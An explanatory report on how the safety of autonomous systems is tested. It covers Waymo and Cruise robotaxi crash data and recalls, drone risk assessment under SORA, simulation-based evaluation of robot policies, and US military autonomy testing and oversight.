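The most detailed independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from July 2021 to December 2024. The cars drove about 50 million miles and had 64 crashes that a person would probably or possibly have reported to the police. Human drivers in the same urban areas drove about 222 billion miles and had about 900,000 police-reported crashes. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06.

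| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 32% | 25–40% |
| With a known injury | 14 | 19% | 11–32% |
| Waymo car hits the vehicle ahead | 2 | 9% | 2–37% |
| Another vehicle hits the Waymo car from behind | 13 | 60% | 35–103% |
| Side impact or angled | 23 | 39% | 26–59% |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 24% | 3–169% |
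| With a cyclist | 3 | 119% | 38–369% |

The overall difference is far too large to be due to chance. The figures for pedestrians and cyclists are too uncertain to show whether Waymo is better or worse than human drivers. There were no deaths, but human drivers would average only about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and would have about a one in three chance of having none.

American companies had to report even trivial contacts, whereas people often don't report a scraped bumper. To compare the two, Teoh and colleagues read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted every "maybe" as a yes, which biases the comparison against Waymo. They excluded interstates and freeways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them at the time.

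Other differences favour Waymo. Nearly half of its cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so the study doesn't show that Waymo matches a careful driver. The areas don't match exactly either, as the human figures for San Francisco include Oakland, where Waymo didn't operate. Waymo's crash rate ranged from 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix to 3% higher in Austin, where it had only two crashes. In San Francisco it was 35% lower. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

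Waymo said the study confirmed its own analysis of 56.7 million miles, which found 79% fewer injury crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The agreement gives some confidence in the methods, but the two studies cover much of the same driving, so their results aren't independent. The company has since claimed 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 170 million miles. Some safety advocates call the data incomplete, as Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*.

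Among the common types of crash, Waymo's advantage on the road was smallest when another vehicle hit its car from behind. This matches the results of replaying fatal crashes in simulation, but it was predictable without a simulator, since a car can do little about a driver who fails to stop behind it.

Waymo's count of collisions in the catalogue leaves out those in which its car is stationary, on the grounds that NIEON would have the same result. But the Waymo car was stopped in 28 of the 64 crashes in service, so the count gives no information about 44% of them.

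### A child behind a double-parked car

When an automated vehicle fails in service, the catalogue may not have included the situation, the simulator may have represented it badly, the pass criterion may not have covered the mistake, or an update may have introduced the fault after the tests. Each of these causes calls for a different remedy.

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica after the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries. Waymo says that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026).

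Waymo had added this kind of situation, in which a pedestrian appears from behind a double-parked vehicle, to its catalogue by 2022. If Waymo's account is right, the car met the tests' requirement to do at least as well as NIEON once the child appeared. But NIEON starts responding only when the surprise occurs, so the comparison doesn't show whether a careful driver would already have slowed down near a school. Two federal agencies are investigating.

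### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars began stopping for these buses but then driving on too soon. On 17 October, after media reports, the federal road-safety agency NHTSA opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove off to clear the road. This could happen even if neither the old feature nor the new prediction method was faulty by itself. System-theoretic process analysis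 (STPA) is used to find such interactions.

An update therefore introduced the fault. Why the tests before the release didn't catch it is less clear, because Waymo hasn't published whether they included a stopped school bus. Even if they did, they may have used the wrong pass criterion. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour but no collisions, so a test that counted only collisions would have passed the car in each case. A suitable test would run until the bus retracts its arm and require the car to stay still until then.

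Waymo updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 to fix school bus violations, after validation it called successful. A year later NHTSA opened a new inquiry because most of the violations had happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has had no citations since March 2026. It is unclear whether the fix was incomplete or the later violations had other causes.

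At least one failure on the road had a cause outside the driving software. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. A catalogue that tests only the driving software would not find this failure. Testers would need scenarios in which the remote assistant gives a wrong answer, and a criterion for when the car should disregard the assistant.

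### Construction zones and floods

Waymo's 2022 tests left out freeways because its service didn't use them. The company added freeway trips in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in 2025, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

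In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cause was giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". If the software didn't recognise the zone, the catalogue may have lacked such zones or the simulator may have made them too easy to detect. If it recognised the zone but drove in anyway, the fault was in its decision, and a test would have caught this only if entering a closed lane counted as a failure. Readers can't determine which applied from the public record, because Waymo hasn't published its freeway catalogue.

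Five of the Phoenix cars misread closures on the same day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. When a human driver misreads a closure, other drivers usually don't, but cars with the same software can all misread it in the same way. The thirteen incidents may therefore involve only a few separate closures. In the same way, thousands of similar tests may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

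Waymo began to resume freeway trips on 25 June, and all of its driverless cars had new software by 29 June. In November, California barred its cars from freeways after further incidents in construction zones. Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country and issued another recall, but was still developing a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The new incidents may have a different cause, but whatever tests Waymo ran in June did not predict them.

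On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping. The sensors worked, but the car responded wrongly. As an interim measure, Waymo kept its cars away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding. Narrowing the ODD in this way is a sensible precaution, but the software may still make the same mistake if a road floods unexpectedly.

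### Police officers and emergency crews

Another recall in November 2026 followed a collision at an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an article on the car-enthusiast site AutoSpies, summarises Waymo's filing. On 8 May, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

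If the tests had included this situation, a collision criterion would have caught the mistake. The cause was therefore more likely a missing or badly simulated scenario than a wrong criterion, although the public accounts don't establish which. An engineer could easily have written a scenario in which an officer signals and the car obeys, but it would not have exposed the mistake unless it also included the blocked view.

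Most interference with emergency crews doesn't cause a crash. In July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told companies to fix problems that had caused their cars to obstruct first responders, as Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. He said crews don't bring extra people to an emergency to move robotaxis. The public accounts don't give enough detail to tell whether the companies left these situations out of their catalogues or judged them by the wrong criterion.

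Crash statistics can't answer the question either. Streetsblog USA argues that they leave out cases where a car blocks an ambulance or passes a stopped school bus, so a car can be safer on average and still cause serious problems in unusual situations. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance doesn't raise its operator's crash rate, even if the patient dies. NHTSA's planned driving tests could cover such cases, but developers can already add their own pass criteria, such as clearing the road within 20 seconds of an officer's request.

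### What Cruise's car did after the collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month and recalled 950 vehicles in November to change how they behave after a collision.

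Many tests would miss the more dangerous mistake, because a simulation that stops at the first contact records only that collision. Kusano and colleagues, for example, leave out the risk of further collisions after the Waymo car's first manoeuvre, because estimating it would require guesses about other drivers. It isn't publicly known how long Cruise's own tests continued.

A useful scenario would start with the collision and vary where the pedestrian ends up, including places where the sensors can barely detect her. The car should stay still unless it can confirm that nobody is underneath or beside it. A rule that always forbids moving would create a different hazard, since pulling over may be right after a light scrape with another car.

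The Cruise car, the Waymo cars at school buses and the Waymo car at the intersection all stopped correctly, then moved when they should have stayed still. Developers could check a whole catalogue for this error by running each scenario for another minute after the car stops. The simulations would take longer, but this would be much less work than inventing thousands of new situations.

The dragging also shows that crash counts give little information about severity. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person might have reported to the police, but a count of this kind would include the dragging as one crash, the same as a crash that only dents a door. Counts also depend on honest reporting, and NHTSA penalised Cruise for failing to report the dragging crash fully.

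### How could a developer show that its tests predict anything?

Waymo's low crash rate is good evidence that its cars drove well on the roads in the IIHS study. It is much weaker evidence that the tests work, because the cars might be safe for reasons the tests don't measure. Every version that carries passengers has passed the tests, so researchers can't compare crash rates on the road between versions that passed and versions that failed.

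The study also couldn't have revealed most of the failures above, because its data end in December 2024, before the school-bus update, and exclude freeways. A developer who used the 68% figure to defend its current tests would be relying on results from older software in a smaller domain.

A better check would be for the developer to predict how often each kind of crash will happen and register the predictions with an outside party before deployment. The developer would also state the software version, the ODD, the exposure to each class of scenario and exactly what counts as an event. The illustrative table below compares such predictions with event counts over 50 million miles of driving. The third column gives the range in which the count would fall at least 95% of the time if the prediction were exactly right.

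| Scenario class | Predicted crashes | Range consistent with the prediction | Crashes in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 10 | 4–17 | 12 |
| Another car turns across the path | 20 | 12–29 | 13 |
| Pedestrian appears from behind a parked vehicle | 2 | 0–5 | 7 |
| Total | 32 | about 21–44 | 32 |

The total matches the prediction, but the tests badly underestimated pedestrian crashes. If the true average were two pedestrian crashes, the chance of seeing seven or more would be only about 0.5%. The developer would then have to find out whether it had underestimated how often pedestrians appear or how often the car hits them. It would have missed this error if it had predicted only the total and not the crashes in each class.

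The outside party should look at all 35 classes together, because one or two could fall outside their range by chance. A single miss is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the tests are useless. The outside party should record any crash that fits none of the registered classes in a separate row, because it shows a gap in the catalogue. Each new software release needs new predictions and a new count.

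The predictions should also include mistakes that don't cause crashes. These mistakes are much more common than serious crashes, so a wrong prediction would show up sooner. For example, the developer could predict how many times its cars will illegally pass a stopped school bus per 1,000 encounters. Waymo's recall filing lists 12 citations but not the number of encounters, so outsiders can't tell whether the cars failed once in a hundred encounters or once in ten thousand.

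Developers may be reluctant to publish a forecast of how many people their cars will hit, but they could give it to the authority under seal and release it with the results. The small number of crashes is a harder problem. Waymo's 64 crashes average fewer than two for each of its 35 groups, too few to check the predictions for most groups. At the same crash rate, 170 million miles would give about six per group, enough to detect a prediction that is wrong by a factor of four but not one that is wrong by 50%.

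## Does the method work for drones, robots and military systems?

Waymo's tests depended on crash databases, traffic law, a model of an attentive driver and having only one task to test. Developers of other physical AI have less accident data, fewer established rules and less developed models of a competent human operator, and their systems perform a wider range of tasks.

| | Road vehicles | Civil drones | General-purpose robots | Military systems |
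|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data on normal use | Millions of recorded encounters | Population maps and flight logs, but few recorded near misses | Mostly held by the companies that run them | Exercises and past conflicts |
| Rules that others follow | Traffic law | Airspace rules | Workplace or household habits | None that an opponent has to respect |
| Human to compare with | A careful driver, though the models disagree | A pilot, or a target failure rate | A different person for every job | A trained operator, if standards exist |
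| Limits on the task | A declared operational design domain (ODD) | A planned route and height | Whatever someone asks for | A mission that can change after purchase |

The methods for writing scenarios, varying them and recording the results carry over to all four columns. Estimating risk from the results becomes harder, because that requires knowing how often each scenario will occur.

### Civil drones: how much evidence is enough?

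Many aviation authorities, including those in the EU, use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for drone flights that are too risky for the simplest rules but don't need full aircraft certification. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, publishes SORA. Its requirements depend on the planned flight, so the same drone can need much stronger evidence over a city than over a field.

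In version 2.5, the operator first finds the ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. A drone up to 1 metre across, flying at no more than 25 m/s over a suburb with fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre, is in class 5. The class falls to 4 if the operator can show that most people will be indoors and that the drone wouldn't go through a roof.

The operator then assesses the risk of meeting a crewed aircraft, on a scale from a to d. The ground and air classes together determine a level from I to VI, called the SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level). The delivery flight is at level III with ground class 4 and air class b, or at level IV if the air class is c, which is usual over a town.

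The level determines how robust each safety measure, such as crew training, maintenance or the link to the pilot, has to be. Robustness is the lower of two ratings, one for how much safety the measure provides and one for how well the operator has demonstrated it, which is called assurance. For low assurance, the operator declares that the measure works. Medium assurance requires supporting evidence, such as tests or simulation, and for high assurance a competent third party has to accept it. A scenario catalogue is therefore most useful from medium assurance upwards. SORA doesn't prescribe a catalogue, but operators who rely on simulation have to show that the simulated environment is valid.

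Level III corresponds to less than about one loss of control per 1,000 flight hours, and level IV to less than about one per 10,000. By the rule of three, an operator could support a level III claim with about 3,000 flight hours without a loss of control, and a level IV claim with about 30,000. Fifty drones that each fly four hours a day would reach these totals in 15 and 150 days. This is far more practical than driving the hundreds of millions of miles needed for cars, because SORA counts losses of control, which are much more common than deaths, and deals separately with the chance that someone is underneath.

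However, population density is an average over an area, and a delivery drone descends towards the place where a customer may be standing. In the earlier example, the drone with the gradually drifting position came within one metre of a person in a garden. A low average density would not have made that person safer, so the operator still needs the scenario tests.

### Robots: does simulated success predict real success?

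A general-purpose robot might both fold laundry and unload a dishwasher. Its software is often a single neural network, called a policy, that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Physical trials are slow because someone has to put the objects back after each attempt, so researchers are trying to replace some trials with simulation.

In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), Zhang, Sha and colleagues built virtual copies of real scenes from video. They compared simulated and physical attempts at packing a soft toy, routing a rope and pushing a T-shaped block, and found that the results were strongly correlated.

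Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared a world model's predictions with more than 1,600 physical trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot. The world model predicted which versions would do better, including with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds.

A high correlation between simulated and physical success rates is useful for choosing between policies, but a safety case needs the actual rates, and the simulated ones can still be wrong. Suppose five policies succeed in 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of physical trials, and in 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 45% of simulated ones. The correlation is perfect, although every simulated rate is half the real one.

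One solution is to measure the simulator's error and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) do this in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They run many simulations and repeat a small number of them with the physical robot. In its simplest form, the estimate is

real success rate ≈ simulated rate over all runs + (real rate − simulated rate) over the paired runs.

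Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 2,000 simulations. In 50 further pairs of simulated and physical trials, it succeeds 39 times in simulation (78%) and 30 times physically (60%). Its estimated physical success rate is 80% + (60% − 78%) = 62%.

Badithela and colleagues found that this reduced the number of physical trials needed for a similarly precise result by about 20–25%. This modest saving is a reason to interpret the high correlations cautiously. In the ideal case, with unlimited simulation, the share of trials saved is ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the simulated and real results of the same attempt. A saving of 25% therefore corresponds to a ρ of only 0.5. The comparison is rough because their statistical method is more cautious than the ideal case, but it shows that a simulator can rank policies well and still predict poorly whether a particular attempt will succeed.

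These comparisons mainly measure task success. By that measure, a robot succeeds if it puts a cup in the sink after knocking a knife off the counter, and fails if it stops because a child's hand is in the way. The DeepMind team also used the world model to look for unsafe behaviour, which is a step towards safety testing. But this search, like the one for near collisions in ACAS X, finds examples of failures without estimating how often they occur.

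The physical trials were also too few to assess rare harm. If the 1,600 trials were spread evenly, each policy version had about 40 attempts at each task. Forty attempts without an injury would be consistent with an injury rate of up to about 7%.

Singh and colleagues at Fujitsu argue that tests of embodied AI must cover more than task success, such as timing, motor limits, human intervention and recovery from unsafe states. For a household robot, testers could start by recording contact force, dropped objects and distance to people in every trial, whether or not the task succeeded.

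### The US process for military systems

Military testers have the same problem with open-ended tasks, and their systems may also carry weapons. US Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must approve such a system before formal development and again before it enters service. The aim is to make unintended attacks unlikely and limit their consequences.

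The directive requires realistic testing, including analysis of unexpected behaviour that emerges when parts of the system interact. After the first operational tests, testers must also check that new software hasn't weakened critical safety features, and examine any new operating state. The armed service that owns the system must monitor whether changes in the system's design or surroundings call for more tests.

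The Department of Defense explains how to produce such evidence in its September 2025 guidebook, which also contains the flight-test case described earlier. The guidebook is advice for developmental testers, who look for problems while a system is still being built. Operational testers later judge whether troops can use the system effectively in realistic conditions.

The recommended process begins with the mission, from which testers and engineers work out which decisions the system has to make, what it needs to know to make them, how to judge each decision and in what conditions the system must work. For example, an uncrewed vehicle carrying supplies along an unmarked track may have to decide whether to continue when the track is partly blocked. It needs to know how wide the gap is and what the ground is like, and its decision is good if it delivers the supplies without hitting anyone or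 getting stuck.

The testers then run many fast simulations, starting with single components such as obstacle detection. They use the results to choose conditions for slower, more realistic tests. The Department of Defense advises against using the slower tests for cases where the system is already known to fail or to succeed easily, because such tests would produce little new evidence.

Information theory provides one way to make that choice. If the predicted chance of a pass is p, the expected information from one more test, in bits, is

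−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A test that the vehicle has a 50% chance of passing gives one bit of information, while a test with a 99% chance gives about 0.08 bits on average. Expensive tests should therefore concentrate on conditions where it is hard to predict whether the vehicle will pass.

This is efficient, but the predictions come from a simulator, which may model mud incorrectly, for example. As with cars, testers should therefore also run track tests on a random sample of the scenarios that the simulator predicts will be easy passes.

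When the realistic tests give different results from the cheap ones, the testers look for a flaw in the models, fix it and rerun the earlier batch. They then repeat the cycle with more components, first with everything the vehicle uses to perceive its surroundings, then with the complete vehicle, and finally with teams of vehicles. Some tests combine a real vehicle with simulated threats. Others replace the vehicle with a cheaper substitute, which for aircraft software can be as simple as a foam model aeroplane.

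Finally, the testers combine the results in an assurance case, the military equivalent of a safety case. The Department of Defense recommends including "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false, and the response to each. For the supply vehicle, one defeater would be that nobody compared the simulated mud with real mud.

A separate onboard monitor can reduce the evidence needed. The monitor checks the autonomous software's decisions and blocks unsafe ones, so testers can concentrate on showing that the monitor works. Zhao and colleagues made the same argument for cars.

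### What counts as enough testing?

The Department of Defense treats the quality of each test and the number of tests as separate issues. Weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and threats can combine in billions or trillions of ways, so the department advises testers to use designed experiments, which vary several factors at once to learn as much as possible from each run.

The guidebook sets no minimum coverage score, which is probably sensible because a developer can easily reach 100% by choosing what goes on the list. But this leaves the programme to decide when to stop testing, often under pressure to deliver. In one of the guidebook's examples, commanders want a system for an upcoming operation. It could save lives, but it hasn't been tested in some of the expected conditions and has already behaved unexpectedly several times. The Department of Defense presents this as an ethical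 problem and doesn't say what the commanders should do.

One way to limit the problem is to approve one task at a time, much as a trainee pilot earns separate qualifications. The supply vehicle might be approved for daytime trips inside a base, then for night trips, and later for open country. A commander would then know which uses are supported by evidence. The comparison with people has limits. The Department of Defense warns that a suitable performance standard for human operators may not exist. A person who qualifies to drive by day also brings common sense to the first night drive, which the vehicle may lack.

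Users may also change the task. American forces bought the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, for fixed targets such as buildings and later found ways to use it against moving vehicles. A human crew could work out the new technique as they went. If commanders move an autonomous surveillance aircraft from a place with reliable satellite positioning to one without it, its earlier test results may no longer apply.

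A system that keeps learning in service will no longer be the system that was tested, even if its mission stays the same. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches, learns to avoid brown surfaces, and might then avoid even a safe dirt road.

### When an opponent chooses the scenario

How often a scenario occurs on the road changes slowly because other drivers are not trying to make the car fail. A military opponent wants the system to fail and can watch it to learn which situations it handles badly. The opponent can also jam the system's signals or feed it false information.

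The illustrative table below shows what this can do to the supply vehicle's failure rate.

| Situation | Failures per encounter | Share of encounters in trials | Share after the opponent adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal signals | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 50% |
| Disrupted signals | 1 in 10 | 1% | 50% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **about 0.1%** | **about 5%** |

The vehicle fails about 46 times as often, although its software is the same and the tests measured both failure rates correctly. The mistake was to assume that disrupted signals would stay rare.

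Several methods described earlier rely on the same assumption. Importance sampling requires p(x), the probability of each case in normal use, but here p(x) depends on what the opponent has learned about the vehicle. Good-Turing estimation requires past events to be a fair sample of future ones. A forecast registered before deployment could be correct in the first month and badly wrong in the third because the opponent has learned more by then.

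A fix may also achieve less than expected. If engineers reduce failures with disrupted signals to 1 in 10,000, the opponent will look for the next weakness. If eᵢ is the share of encounters in situation i and pᵢ is the failure rate there, then

Σ eᵢ pᵢ ≤ the largest pᵢ.

If the list includes every situation the opponent can create, the overall failure rate can't exceed the rate in the worst situation, whatever the opponent does. This gives a cautious bound without any exposure data, but it requires many more tests. Supporting an average failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 random tests without a failure. If the opponent can choose among 100 situations, each needs its own bound. To be 95% confident that all 100 bounds hold, the testers need about 7,600 passes in each situation, or 760,000 in total.

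The bound may be too pessimistic, since no opponent can create every situation at will. Interfering with signals, for example, takes equipment and may reveal where the opponent is. Intelligence analysts could estimate what an opponent can do and how often, and testers could report a range of risks instead of a single figure. But if the opponent finds a situation that isn't on the list, neither the range nor the bound holds.

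For adversarial testing, the Department of Defense recommends running repeated rounds with simulated opponents, checking whether layers of defence work together, and analysing how each weakness would affect the mission. After the system enters service, a "red team" should keep trying to make it fail. The guidebook warns that the testers' assumptions about an opponent may not match a real one. A red team from the same organisation may also share the designers' blind spots.

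It would help to report how the results change as the red team learns. If the vehicle completes 95% of its trips in the first round and 60% in the fifth, averaging all the rounds hides that drop, which is the most important result. The testers should also record how much the red team knew, because a real opponent might know less at first but have years to learn.

Methods for testing road vehicles still work for hazards that don't depend on an opponent. For example, a supply vehicle can run over a soldier in its own depot, and testers can estimate that risk from how people and vehicles normally move there. A military safety case should separate these risks from those an opponent can influence, because only risks that don't depend on an opponent have a reasonably stable rate.

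### Can government evaluators reproduce the evidence?

Contractors are more confident about scenario testing. *Sim to Field* (Singh, Kacprzynski and colleagues, 2025), from the American defence contractor Booz Allen, describes a catalogue that links every scenario to a mission risk. The developer runs thousands of variations, including sensor faults and an opponent's tactics. Singh and colleagues say the result is "a body of test evidence that government evaluators can reproduce".

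The article gives no example of a government evaluator doing so. Its main case is an autonomous racing car, which hasn't yet beaten a human driver in demonstrations. Racing thoroughly tests control at high speed, but it takes place on a known circuit, and the other cars aren't trying to deceive the sensors. Booz Allen also sells this kind of work, so the article is better read as a proposal than as evidence that the method works.

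The proposal is sound and close to what the guidebook recommends, but it is much less certain whether the government's evaluators have the software and simulator they would need to rerun the tests. The Department of Defense recommends government-owned simulators, to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's interests, and warns that programmes may have to negotiate access to the software in their contracts. It also describes realistic simulation tools for testing autonomy as undeveloped or in their infancy. The few test tools that exist mostly serve a single programme, which makes it hard to follow Booz Allen's suggestion of replaying the same tests in several simulators.

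The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the testing of weapons in general, not only autonomous ones, in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). It found that the department's main policies on developmental and operational testing don't establish whether testers get access to digital twins, the detailed computer models of a system that a contractor builds during design. It also found that the department's digital engineering policy, which Booz Allen cites as a foundation for its approach, gives testers no defined way to ask for access while a programme is planning its purchase.

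GAO also reviewed documents from eight weapons programmes and found no evidence that they had adopted its recommended testing practices, including the use of digital twins. Some testers may still have informal access, and the Army's test command already simulates its vehicle ranges. But Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that testers depend on the programmes for money to buy digital tools. A programme can therefore limit how closely anyone examines its product. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

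Reproducing results also requires staff. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing independently of the armed services, which have their own test teams. Under Directive 3000.09, it directs the data collection and extra testing when an autonomous weapon changes after its first operational tests. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He said a review had found redundant work that the law didn't require.

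Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarises a further GAO report on the effects. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some had finished testing, merged or ended, so the fall doesn't show how many lost a check they still needed. But the remaining staff said they were covering more programmes, often outside their expertise. They named a gap in electronic warfare, which includes jamming, one of the main ways an opponent can make a system fail more often. GAO found a greater risk that problems would go undetected, but it didn't confirm any case of one reaching troops.

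Outsiders can now check even less, because by August 2026 the office had taken its public reports off its open website. Readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The concern is reasonable, since a list of failed scenarios would reveal weaknesses that an opponent would otherwise have to find. Two members of Congress replied that the public reports help ensure that critical faults get fixed.

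Secrecy makes independent evaluators inside the government more important, because nobody else can rerun the tests. The office could still publish facts that would be of little use to an opponent, such as how many tests a system underwent, whether the acceptance criteria were set before testing, and whether anyone other than the contractor reproduced the results.
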